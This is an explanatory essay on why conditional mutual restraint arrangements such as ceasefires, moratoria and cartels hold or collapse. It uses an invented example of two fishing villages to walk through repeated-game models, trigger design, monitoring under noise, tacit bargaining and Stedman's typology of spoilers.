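# Why some conditional mutual restraint arrangements hold and others collapse

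## What conditional mutual restraint is

Conditional mutual restraint is an arrangement in which each party limits an activity provided the others limit theirs. Examples include ceasefires, moratoria on nuclear testing (the first began in 1958), trade truces, and cartels in which producers hold back output to keep prices up. Several proposals since 2023 for slowing AI development take the same form. Some of these arrangements last for decades and others for days, and researchers in game theory, conflict studies and economics have tried, mostly separately, to explain why.

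### The parts of the arrangement

In an invented example, two fishing villages, Norby and Sundby, lie on opposite shores of a lake. Perch spawn in the shallows for six weeks each spring. They are easy to net there, but heavy netting in those weeks leaves fewer fish for everyone in later years. The two councils agree that each village will keep its nets ashore during spawning for as long as the other does.

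Netting in those six weeks is the restrained activity. The arrangement also needs a trigger, which is the event or finding that entitles a party to resume. Here, the trigger is a net from the other village in the water. The arrangement also needs monitoring, which is any means by which the parties learn whether the others are complying. Norby might post a lookout on the jetty or check what Sundby's fishmonger is selling. A violation is any act the arrangement forbids, whether or not it is deliberate. A deckhand who sets a net because he got the date wrong has committed a violation, and so has a skipper who sets one in defiance of his council.

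Written agreements often don't specify how compliance will be checked. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) reports that about 70% of ceasefires contain no provisions for monitoring or verification. The parties presumably watch each other anyway, but they lack a source of information that both sides trust.

If Norby had announced that it would stop netting in spring whatever Sundby did, its pledge would have been unilateral and unconditional. Many arms control moratoria start out close to this. Cleobury's RSIS paper *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) describes a moratorium as a voluntary suspension that binds only the state announcing it, which can revoke it at any time and seldom offers verification. Such a pledge can easily become conditional, though. After the United States left the INF Treaty, which had banned a class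 of land-based missiles, Russia proposed a moratorium on developing those missiles. It later warned that its own restraint would end if the United States carried out its plan to station short- and medium-range missiles in Europe and Asia. Because Washington had refused the proposed moratorium, Russia's pledge was conditional but not mutual.

Conditional mutual restraint also differs from a rule backed by an outside enforcer. If a county inspector could fine either village, each would comply for fear of the fine, and the other's conduct would matter much less. States have no such inspector, so Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, concluded that cooperation between them cannot depend on hierarchy or central enforcement and has to be compatible with self-help. Cartels are in the same position because no court will enforce an illegal price agreement. In all these cases,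 the main penalty for a violation is that the other side resumes the conduct it had been holding back from. The lack of an enforcer also weakens promises about the future. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that decision makers cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be content under its next leader.

### Two games

Whether the villages can keep their bargain depends first on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose a season in which neither fishes is worth 3 to each village, and a season in which both fish is worth 1. If only one fishes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Norby's payoff comes first in each cell.

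| | Sundby rests | Sundby fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Norby rests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Norby fishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. The temptation to defect alone (here 5) exceeds the reward for cooperating together (3), which exceeds the punishment for defecting together (1), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Norby does better by fishing whether Sundby rests (5 against 3) or fishes (1 against 0). The same holds for Sundby, so both fish and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual fishing is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side can gain by changing only its own move. Taking turns fishing alone would also be worse than both resting, since 5 and 0 average 2.5.

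If the stock is so thin that netting by one village is enough to ruin it, the payoff for fishing alone might fall from 5 to 2. Norby still wants to fish if Sundby fishes, but if Sundby rests, Norby now prefers to rest as well, because resting yields 3 and fishing yields 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can take a deer only if they all stay at their posts. It has two equilibria, and both villages prefer the one in which they both rest.

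They may still miss it. If Norby's council puts the chance that Sundby will rest at *p*, it expects 3*p* from resting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from fishing, so resting is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. The threshold is higher in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), where a hunter gets 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare whatever the partner does, and 0 for waiting alone. Hunting deer is then the better choice only when the chance that the partner will do the same is above three quarters, so a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either will take the hare.

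The two games call for different remedies. In the assurance game, information can be enough, so the matter may be settled if Norby's people can count the nets in Sundby's boathouse. In the prisoner's dilemma, Norby would learn from the same visit that it could safely earn 5, unless something else made violation unprofitable. Without a warden, the deterrent is usually the prospect that the other side will abandon its own restraint next season. A party that offers only reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma gets exploited, while threats in an assurance game can frighten a partner who only wanted to be sure the other side would comply. Jervis describes how suspicion spreads, as each hunter who voices it gives the others a reason to leave their posts.

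Parties do not always know, or ask, which game they are in. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered three cases. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost; if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage; if both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would have been spent. He favoured building. He left out the case in which neither built, and Jervis notes that this strongly biased the analysis. It also left out the comparison that separates the two games, which is whether Britain would gain more from building alone, after paying for the line, than from leaving the border without railways.

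In either game, a party's choice depends partly on how much it would lose if the other cheated. Jervis thought fear of this loss was the strongest force driving states apart. A side that could survive the loss can wait to see what the other does, but one that couldn't will act on the first ambiguous sign. If Norby has full cellars, it can lose a season's perch and respond next spring, but if it is already hungry, it may put its nets out because of a rumour.

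Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes a fixed chance of 0.6 that the dilemma will be played again, and allows two policies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. With the lake's numbers, two villages that both follow the conditional policy can expect 7.5 each over the whole run. A village that always fishes against a conditional partner gets 6.5. If both always fish, they get 2.5 each, and a conditional village facing one that always fishes gets 1.5. Each village therefore does best by following the conditional policy if the other does, and by always fishing if the other always fishes, as in a stag hunt. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of playing again turns the problem into one of trust but doesn't solve it.

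*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, holds that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. This objection has some force, because real parties can restrain themselves by degrees, they dispute what the payoffs are, and one of them may want a six-week rest where the other would accept four. The matrices are best used to state what a party would have to believe for restraint to make sense to it.

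### How arrangements end

The villages' bargain can collapse if one village resumes fishing, with or without good grounds, and the other follows. It can also expire after six weeks, when both can fish again without breaking it. Drafters plan for expiry. The *Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook* from PILPG, a group of lawyers who advise on peace negotiations, covers expiry on a set date, expiry on a date or when a condition is met, and renewal. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains fixed terms as a kind of insurance, because states that cannot foresee how an agreement will turn out may refuse to sign one without an end date. In a random sample of agreements, she found support for the prediction that fixed terms become more common as uncertainty and risk aversion rise, and less common as such terms become more costly.

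Finally, a fuller arrangement can replace the original, as when Norby and Sundby set up a joint fishery board with quotas for the whole year. In civil wars, a preliminary ceasefire has ended well if a definitive one replaces it. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) describes preliminary ceasefires as those that include some means of supporting compliance and prepare the ground for a settlement, and definitive ones as those that set out how at least one side will disarm or join a common army.

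The parties may disagree about which ending they are heading for. According to FIIA's *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements* (2025), when President Trump met European leaders in August 2025 to discuss Ukraine, he stressed stopping the killing, while they spoke of a ceasefire as the first step towards a broader settlement.

How long an arrangement lasts is therefore a poor measure of its success. A truce meant to last six weeks has succeeded if it lasts six weeks. Clayton, Nathan and Wiehler, as summarised by Bara and colleagues, distinguish a ceasefire's immediate objective of stopping the violence from its underlying purpose, such as letting aid through or building trust before talks. A ceasefire can achieve that purpose even if some shooting continues.

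An arrangement's long duration can be just as misleading about whether it restrains violence. Jensehaugen and Rustad (2026), in *Does 'ceasefire' still have any real meaning?*, counted more than 1,000 Palestinians killed in Gaza between the signing of the ceasefire in October 2025 and 18 June 2026. That was far below the rate of the preceding two years, but it reached the threshold at which the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source of statistics on armed conflict, classes a conflict as a war. Neither side had declared the ceasefire over. Jensehaugen and Rustad suggest that whoever did so would be blamed for restarting the war, and that Hamas, as the weaker party, expected an open return to war to be far worse for it. A study that recorded only the date of formal termination would have counted this ceasefire as still in force. Other ceasefires persist because they benefit someone.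 Clayton and colleagues mention parties that use the pause in fighting to rearm, and truces that keep violence at a level the leaders can tolerate while negotiations make no progress.

An arrangement can last because it requires little or no restraint. If Norby and Sundby promised not to net in January, when the lake is frozen, they could keep the promise forever without changing what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, use the term depth for how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement that has lasted ten years is a greater achievement than a shallow one that has lasted as long, because deep agreements are harder to sustain. In their model of a trade agreement, which starts from tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support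 a cut of 5%, but even the threat of endless retaliation supports no cut deeper than about 37%.

### The selection effect

Some scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little of them. This is a selection effect, a misleading association that arises when certain terms are adopted mainly in easy cases or mainly in hard ones.

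Differences between the villages that hire inspectors and those that don't can reverse a finding. Imagine 200 lakes like Norby's. On 100 of them the villages trust each other, and 10 of their bargains would collapse within five years without an inspector. On the other 100 the villages are feuding, and 60 would collapse. An inspector prevents a third of collapses in either group, but only the feuding villages hire one. A researcher will then count 40 collapses on the inspected lakes and 10 on the rest, and may well conclude that inspectors do harm. If only the trusting villages hire inspectors instead, the count is about 7 on the inspected lakes and 60 on the rest, which makes inspectors seem far more effective than they are.

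Studies of peacekeeping face this problem because peacekeepers are not sent at random. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna first examined where peacekeepers go, then tried to control for whatever already made a case hard. After that adjustment, she found that peacekeepers make peace after civil wars more stable. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she addresses the same doubt about the text of agreements, namely that a strong agreement merely reflects how unlikely the war was to resume anyway. Statistical controls cannot remove the worry entirely, since researchers can adjust only for the difficulties they have thought to measure.

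### Monitoring, spoilers and unclear triggers

Suppose that in the third week of the spawning season somebody from Norby finds a net in the reeds.

Conditional mutual restraint can fail because of poor monitoring, when the parties cannot tell who committed a violation or do not discover it promptly. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, includes the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection among the things that make cooperation more or less likely, because a party cannot respond to conduct it cannot see. The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other side. This lag becomes dangerous when one party attempts a breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a lead before the others can respond. The others must then act within the response window, the time left before the violator's gains become decisive. If monitoring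 decides these cases, arrangements of equal difficulty should last longer when the parties can see more of each other's conduct and see it sooner.

Practitioners disagree about how much monitoring can achieve. The HD Centre's *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (2004), a background paper for mediators, holds that a few monitors can help if the parties are willing, but even a large number may fail if they are not. Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) finds that monitors are better suited to building confidence and keeping communication open than to policing, because punishing violations can make the parties defensive and lead them to withdraw. This advice fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma.

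Or perhaps the net belongs to a trader from up the valley who sells perch out of season, and who tied Sundby's floats to it so that Norby would find them. He is a spoiler, a person or group inside or outside the arrangement that acts to make it fail. Spoilers on the inside can include splinter groups, which Bara and colleagues list among the sources of violence during ceasefires. If spoilers are the main cause of collapse, arrangements should break down even when both leaders want to continue them, and extra monitoring should help only to the extent that it shows who was responsible.

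In another version, everyone knows that the net belongs to Sundby's schoolteacher, who says he put it there to catch eels. But the councils never discussed eels, or whether one small net entitles Norby to launch its whole fleet, and closer monitoring would not settle either question. India's 1997 ceasefire with Naga separatists, which Bara and colleagues discuss, was also short on detail. Different actors within the Indian state interpreted it differently and tried to shape it to match, and violence continued. The remedy is to write down which acts count as violations and what response each permits. However, insisting on that much detail can prevent an agreement, since two councils that could never have agreed about eels were still able to agree about perch.

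Any of these explanations has to account for a collapse better than a simpler one, that breaking the agreement became more profitable. If the price of perch triples, Norby may put its nets out even if the lookout is at his post, no trader is in the reeds and every clause of the agreement is clear.

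## Repeated-game models of reciprocal restraint

When the price of perch triples, Norby gains more by fishing this spring, but it has to weigh that gain against the following springs, when Sundby will fish too. Game theorists model this choice as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

### The threat to resume for good

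Skyrms's conditional policy is to rest until the other side fishes, then fish every season after that. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, written *T*, *R* and *P*, are 5, 3 and 1 on the lake. The discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a village values the next season relative to this one. If *d* is 0.9, a catch worth 10 next spring counts as 9 today, and the same catch a year later counts as 8.1.

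If both villages always rest, Norby gets *R* every season, and the whole stream is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. If Norby fishes now, it gets *T* once and *P* in every later season, which comes to *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Resting is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the lake's numbers the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a 0.6 chance of playing again was enough in Skyrms's version. At a *d* of 0.9, Norby would gain 2 at once by fishing but lose 2 in every later season, a loss worth 18 today. If a price spike raised the value of fishing alone to 15 for a single spring, the immediate gain would be 12 and Norby would still rest. A council with a *d* of 0.8 would fish that spring, because it would value the later losses at 8.

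A low *d* can come from impatience or from doubt that there will be a next season. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) cites Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies stopped cooperating with him because they thought his prospects were hopeless. A minister who expects to lose office in the autumn may also have a low *d*, however patient he is.

Few parties would threaten to resume for good over a single violation. Tit-for-tat is a milder rule that starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same four payoffs as the lake. Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, the simplest program, and it won. It won again in a second round with 62 entries. But the milder punishment requires more patience. Against tit-for-tat, a village can fish one spring,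 hold back the next while the other village fishes, and then repeat the cycle, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Axelrod calculated that this yields more than steady restraint whenever *d* is below two thirds. When *d* is between 0.5 and two thirds, the threat of permanent resumption would sustain the bargain but tit-for-tat would not.

### Late discovery, breakout and end dates

All this assumes that Sundby learns of a violation in time to respond the following spring. If the detection lag is *L* seasons, Norby collects *T* in each of them before its payoff falls to *P*. It will then rest only if

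*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *d*^*L* is *d* multiplied by itself *L* times. With *d* at 0.9, six seasons give 0.53, which is above the threshold of 0.5, and seven give 0.48, which is below it. The bargain can therefore tolerate a lag of six seasons but not seven. At a *d* of 0.8 the limit is three seasons, and at 0.95 it is thirteen. Axelrod concluded that arms control agreements can be stable only if the other side can detect violations soon enough.

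The formula also assumes that Sundby can still punish Norby once it finds out. Suppose three seasons of secret netting would pay for a motor trawler, and with it Norby could take 5 every season from then on, whatever Sundby did. The response window is then three seasons. If Sundby needs longer than that to discover the netting, no discount factor is high enough to stop Norby, since it would get 5 in every season instead of 3. Greater patience doesn't help, because a patient village also values the trawler's future catches.

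Most breakouts would be less certain than this. If a breakout succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in mutual fishing, the condition for restraint becomes *d*^*L*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. With *d* at 0.9 and discovery within a season, Norby will try a breakout if its chance of success is above about 44%. If discovery takes three seasons, the threshold falls to about 31%. Even a perfectly patient village would try a breakout that worked more than half the time. Models of a pause in AI development also depend on whether others discover a breakout before it succeeds.

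A known end date also undermines the threat. If the villages agree to rest for exactly ten springs, neither has any future cooperation to lose in the tenth, so both will fish. Since both expect this, resting in the ninth spring gains them nothing, and they will fish then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier spring, back to the first. Axelrod repeats this argument and notes that it fails when the players don't know which round will be the last.

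Yet states often sign fixed-term agreements, and the prospect of renewal can explain why these don't all unravel. Suppose the villages' bargain lapses every year and they renew it with probability *r*, provided nobody has broken it. The product *dr* then replaces *d*, so if *d* is 0.9, the chance of renewal must be at least 56% for restraint to hold. A party that announces early that it will not renew may therefore lose the restraint it was counting on for the rest of the term.

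### Errors and forgiveness

Noise means errors in carrying out a policy or in observing the other side, which make compliance look like violation or the reverse. Suppose both villages play tit-for-tat and a Norby deckhand sets a net by mistake. The next spring, Sundby copies Norby and fishes, while Norby copies Sundby's earlier restraint and rests. The spring after that, they swap. They keep alternating until somebody makes another mistake, which is as likely to lead to both fishing as to both resting.

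Over a long run, the villages spend a quarter of their seasons both resting, a quarter both fishing, and half with one fishing alone. Each averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25, compared with 3 if both always rested. They would average the same if they decided by tossing coins. Rarer errors delay the first lapse but don't change the long-run average. If each village errs once in 100 seasons, the first error will come after about 50 seasons on average.

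Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) showed that even the slightest noise makes tit-for-tat perform drastically worse, and that some unconditional generosity can fix this without inviting exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat answers restraint with restraint but randomly forgives some fraction of violations. Eventually one side lets a violation pass, and both return to restraint.

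The safe amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. Against a village that forgives a fraction *g* of violations, a partner that fishes every spring averages 1 + 4*g*, which exceeds 3 only if *g* is above one half. A partner that fishes every other spring does better, averaging (5 + 3*g*)/2, which exceeds 3 when *g* is above one third. So a patient village on this lake can forgive up to one violation in three. The table gives long-run averages per season. In the middle column, each village makes an error once in 100 moves, and in the last column, neither makes errors.

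| Violations forgiven | Both villages use the rule | A partner that always fishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| One in ten | 2.91 | 1.40 |
| One in three | 2.97 | 2.33 |

Forgiving one violation in ten recovers most of the losses caused by errors and gives a persistent violator little benefit. A village that doubts its neighbour's intentions would do well to forgive no more often than that.

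In simulations where successful rules spread, rules that forgive some violations have done better than strict tit-for-tat. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced a 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, using 121 rules that all made occasional errors. Rules that almost always violated restraint spread early. Tit-for-tat had nearly eliminated them by the 250th generation, then lost ground to versions that forgave about 10%, 20% and finally 30% of violations. When Grim placed the players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours, the most successful rule forgave two thirds of violations. Forgiving this often works because forgiving players have forgiving neighbours and copy whichever of them does best, but two states that face only each other can't count on either condition.

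Another remedy is contrition, which means accepting the other side's retaliation for one's own mistake without answering it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players who had. But contrition requires a party to know that it made the mistake. Norby can apologise for its deckhand, but it will see no reason to apologise for a net that Sundby mistakenly thought it saw.

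Permanent punishment looks worse once errors are possible. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (a 2021 paper) compared this strategy, known as a grim trigger, with limited retaliation in games where players can revise their moves until a deadline. In one case, players had a 2% chance of slipping each time they could revise. Under the grim trigger, a single slip led to punishment until the deadline, whereas limited retaliation let the players recover and kept their payoffs high.

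### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Overlooking a violation can destroy an arrangement even when the parties are sure it was an accident. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes such a case. The members of a cartel cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand drops. The firms agree on a trigger price, and each produces its restricted share as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, they all produce what they would without a cartel for a fixed number of periods, then resume their restraint.

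In the equilibrium of this model, no firm ever cheats, because the added risk of setting off a price war exactly offsets the profit from producing slightly more. Every price war therefore results from weak demand, and every firm knows this. The firms must still go through with each price war, because if they excused low prices on the ground that nobody had cheated, any firm could overproduce without consequence, and one soon would.

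Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week of cooperation, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then cooperate for 40 weeks on average between price wars, so they spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, one of the cartels on which economists have tested the model.

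The villages might face the same problem if they could not watch each other's nets at night and had only a midsummer count of young perch to go by. Both poaching and a cold spring would lower the count. Under a Green–Porter rule, both fleets would respond to a low count by fishing for, say, the next two springs and then resting again. A visitor who arrived in one of those two springs would probably conclude that someone had cheated and the bargain had collapsed. Economists had usually made the same inference about cartels, taking recurring price wars as a sign that collusion was breaking down, and Green and Porter objected to it.

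The firms can make price wars rarer and shorter by restricting output less in normal times, which leaves each with less to gain by cheating. In the model, this can be worth the lost profit. For the villages, it would mean a shorter closed season, which is a shallower agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

The right severity of punishment is harder to settle. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that some of the best arrangements in the Green–Porter setting need only two levels of output and a rule for which prices lead to each. Pearce later explained that punishing less severely over a wider range of prices generally wastes profit, because the wider range separates good conduct from bad less well (reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010). On this view, parties should punish rarely and severely,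 on the clearest evidence available.

Axelrod recommended something closer to the opposite, returning perhaps nine tenths of a tit for a tat, promptly, so that a quarrel would die down. His example was Richard Betts's proposal that NATO should automatically move one American division for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. The two recommendations suit different conditions. Firms in the cartel all see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together and nobody mistakes the punishment for a fresh offence. Rival armies mostly have separate reports, and a side that believes it has complied will see retaliation as aggression, so a mild response is safer. A joint monitoring body could give both sides the same information, as the market price does for the cartel, and this might be useful even if its reports were not very accurate.

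### Choosing a trigger

Suppose a pact is reviewed every three months. A review raises an alarm 90% of the time when somebody is violating the pact, but also 5% of the time when everyone has complied. If a single alarm entitles the parties to permanently resume the conduct they had agreed to restrain, a pact that everybody keeps will last an average of 1/0.05, or 20, reviews (five years), compared with 1.1 reviews for a pact that somebody is violating.

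If the trigger is two alarms in a row, the average wait for it is (1 + *a*)/*a*² reviews, where *a* is the chance of an alarm at each review. On average, a compliant pact now lasts 420 reviews, or 105 years, and detecting a steady violator takes 2.3 reviews. The change delays detection by less than four months and extends the compliant pact by a century. This is usually a good trade, but it would be a bad one if the response window were only five months.

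Waiting for a second alarm also makes a mistaken accusation less likely. If a violation is under way in one of every 50 reviews, a single alarm is correct only about 27% of the time, because false alarms from the many reviews without a violation outnumber the true ones. Two alarms in a row are correct about 87% of the time, if the violation continues through both reviews.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If a badly calibrated instrument caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another. If half of all false alarms repeated at the next review, the compliant pact would last 42 reviews instead of 420. Sending a different inspector with a different instrument may therefore help more than adding a third review with the same instrument.

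A careful violator can also exploit the rule by cheating until there is an alarm, behaving for one review, and then starting again. With the same error rates, it will last about 42 reviews and cheat in roughly half of them. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two violations in a row, has the same weakness. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (a 2016 paper) describes it as the more tolerant rule, but a village that fishes every other spring against it receives payoffs of 5 and 3 in alternate springs and never provokes a response.

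A rule with a longer memory can help, such as one under which a party resumes the restrained activity only after three alarms in any eight reviews. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* found that nearly all the cooperative rules it had identified as stable, which respond to several past rounds, remained approximately stable when errors were extremely rare. An error rate of 5% is a harder test than that. The parties could also respond to the first alarm with a lesser consequence, such as an immediate inspection, and resume the activity only if the inspectors find a violation.

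### Small steps and tacit bargaining

Parties can also change the game by dividing what is at stake. Schelling (1980) imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they split their gifts into small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. When parties cannot divide the main issue, Schelling advised finding minor issues to practise on.

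Strictly, the argument about known end dates applies here too, since whoever owes the last payment could withhold it. But doing so would save him only one instalment. With instalments of a thousand dollars, each donor will finish if a reputation for keeping promises is worth more than that to him, and expecting both to finish gives each a reason to make the earlier payments.

Small steps also make the future matter more, because the next move comes sooner. A council that values next year at only 0.3 of this year would break an annual bargain. If the parties divided the bargain into monthly moves with a twelfth of the stake in each, the same council would value the next month at about 0.9 of this one, well above the threshold. This works only if the other side finds violations within the month. If finding them takes a year, *d*^*L* is 0.3 again and dividing the bargain doesn't help. Axelrod's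 example is Israel's withdrawal from Sinai after the 1973 war, which Henry Kissinger arranged in stages, coordinated with Egyptian steps towards normal relations.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. A recipient may not believe a donor government that threatens to end all aid over any misuse, but the donor can credibly threaten to cut a little for each small misuse. The limits must also be clear, because if they are vague, the threatened party will see that both sides would rather find an excuse than have the threat carried out. Schelling therefore advised tying threats to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon, even when the real concern is its use. A violator can also exploit small steps if the only available response is a large one, because no single step seems to justify that response.

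None of this explains how restraint begins between parties who are already competing. Axelrod proved that constant violation by both sides is stable at every discount factor, because a party that restrains itself alone only loses. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to begin mutual restraint, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the other to reciprocate, while keeping the means to retaliate. If the other side does reciprocate, the next concession can be larger.

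If both villages have been fishing the lake every spring, Norby loses only 1 by resting alone for a season. If Sundby then joins it for good, Norby gains 2 a season from the next spring on, worth 18 today when *d* is 0.9. Resting first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of Sundby joining is above about 6%. The calculation changes if Norby could lose the lake through one unanswered concession, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small.

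Such exchanges need no agreement. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, say that a state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence another's policy through its own behaviour rather than through diplomatic communication. They call this bargaining rather than coercion because the result requires some voluntary cooperation from both states. For example, a state at war might refrain from using chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

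However, actions are harder to interpret than words. In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson compared tacit bargaining with negotiation and unilateral action when states misrepresent their aims, have imperfect intelligence, misinterpret each other or lack full control of their own forces. If a government cancels a bomber to encourage its rival to reciprocate, the rival may attribute the decision to a tight budget. Announcing the purpose in advance, as Osgood advised, makes that mistake less likely, though the rival may still doubt the explanation.

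### What the models leave open

As in Skyrms's example, villages that could sustain restraint may still fish every spring, so passing the threshold of 0.5 does not establish how likely restraint is. Nobody can observe a government's discount factor directly either, so an analyst can explain any collapse afterwards by saying it was too low. Claims about detection lags are easier to test, because outsiders can sometimes date both a violation and its discovery.

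The success of particular rules may not generalise either. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs Axelrod chose. When Axelrod reran that tournament with a 1% chance of misperceiving each move, tit-for-tat still came first, despite long runs of retaliation. Molander's result concerns two tit-for-tat players facing each other indefinitely, whereas Axelrod's players met varied opponents, many of them less forgiving.

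The calculations also assume that each village knows what the other wants. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) drops this assumption and models two rivals who learn about each other gradually from imperfect observations. The repeated model can produce spirals of conflict, traps and cycles. In such a setting, a false alarm does more damage than the lost season alone, because it also changes what Sundby believes about Norby.

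These models also assume that the parties have already settled the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. If the bargain will last for decades, Norby has reason to hold out for a six-week closed season when Sundby offers four, and both may go on fishing while they wait for the other to give in. In separate work on arming, Fearon noted that theorists had commonly modeled arms races as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and was surprised that a fuller model was still missing. The dilemma has only two moves, arm or refrain, but a state that fears it is falling behind may also consider attacking.

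In all of these games, Norby is a single player. No skipper can defy the council, and nobody from up the valley can plant a net in the reeds.

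## Models of spoilers and of the cost of inspection

If the trader from up the valley plants a net in the reeds, Norby has to decide whether Sundby's council sent him, let him through or never knew about him. Scholars of civil war have studied this kind of problem closely, because a peace agreement can leave out armed groups that would rather keep fighting.

### Stedman's types of spoiler

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), a revision of a 1997 article, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. By this definition, spoilers can exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact.

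An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to carry out its main obligations. The Khmer Rouge, for example, signed Cambodia's peace accords and then refused to demobilise. Inside spoilers tend to comply enough to look sincere while secretly keeping their forces ready, which inspectors may detect. An outside spoiler has no part in the agreement and attacks it openly, usually wanting the attacks to be noticed. It often assassinates moderates or carries out massacres when talks make progress.

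Stedman also classified spoilers by their goals and recommended how the custodian should respond to each type. The custodian is the outside body that oversees the agreement, which in the 1990s was usually the United Nations.

| Type | What it wants | Recommended response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Redress of a grievance, a share of power or basic security | Meet the demand, if the other parties can accept it | Force may lead it to escalate |
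| Greedy | More or less, depending on cost and risk | Set norms of conduct, then reward and punish by them over a long period | Concessions alone invite new demands |
| Total | All power, whatever the cost | Defeat it, or go ahead without it | Concessions strengthen it |

A limited spoiler may still fight hard, because its few demands can be non-negotiable. In what Stedman called the "departing-train" strategy, the peace process goes ahead without a total spoiler. In Cambodia, the UN set a date for elections and held them despite a Khmer Rouge boycott.

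A response that works on one spoiler can encourage another. President Habyarimana of Rwanda signed a peace agreement in August 1993 but delayed forming the transitional government it required, while the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, rejected the agreement. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless Habyarimana formed the government. That put pressure on him but emboldened the CDR, which stood to gain if the peacekeepers left. In the genocide that followed in 1994, Hutu extremists killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

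Stedman examined five cases from the 1990s. The custodians succeeded with RENAMO, a limited spoiler in Mozambique, and with the Khmer Rouge, using roughly the response in the table both times. They failed in Rwanda, where they threatened to leave, and in Angola and Cambodia, where they mainly tried to win over two greedy spoilers, one in each country, with concessions. The theory fits all five cases, but those cases helped to shape it, and Stedman called the findings provisional.

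The scheme is also hard to use as events unfold. A party that keeps soldiers it promised to disarm may be afraid of its enemy, hoping for better terms or waiting to seize power. Stedman acknowledged this difficulty. Analysts disagreed about whether Habyarimana was an extremist or a pragmatist whom extremists had constrained, and his delays were consistent with either view.

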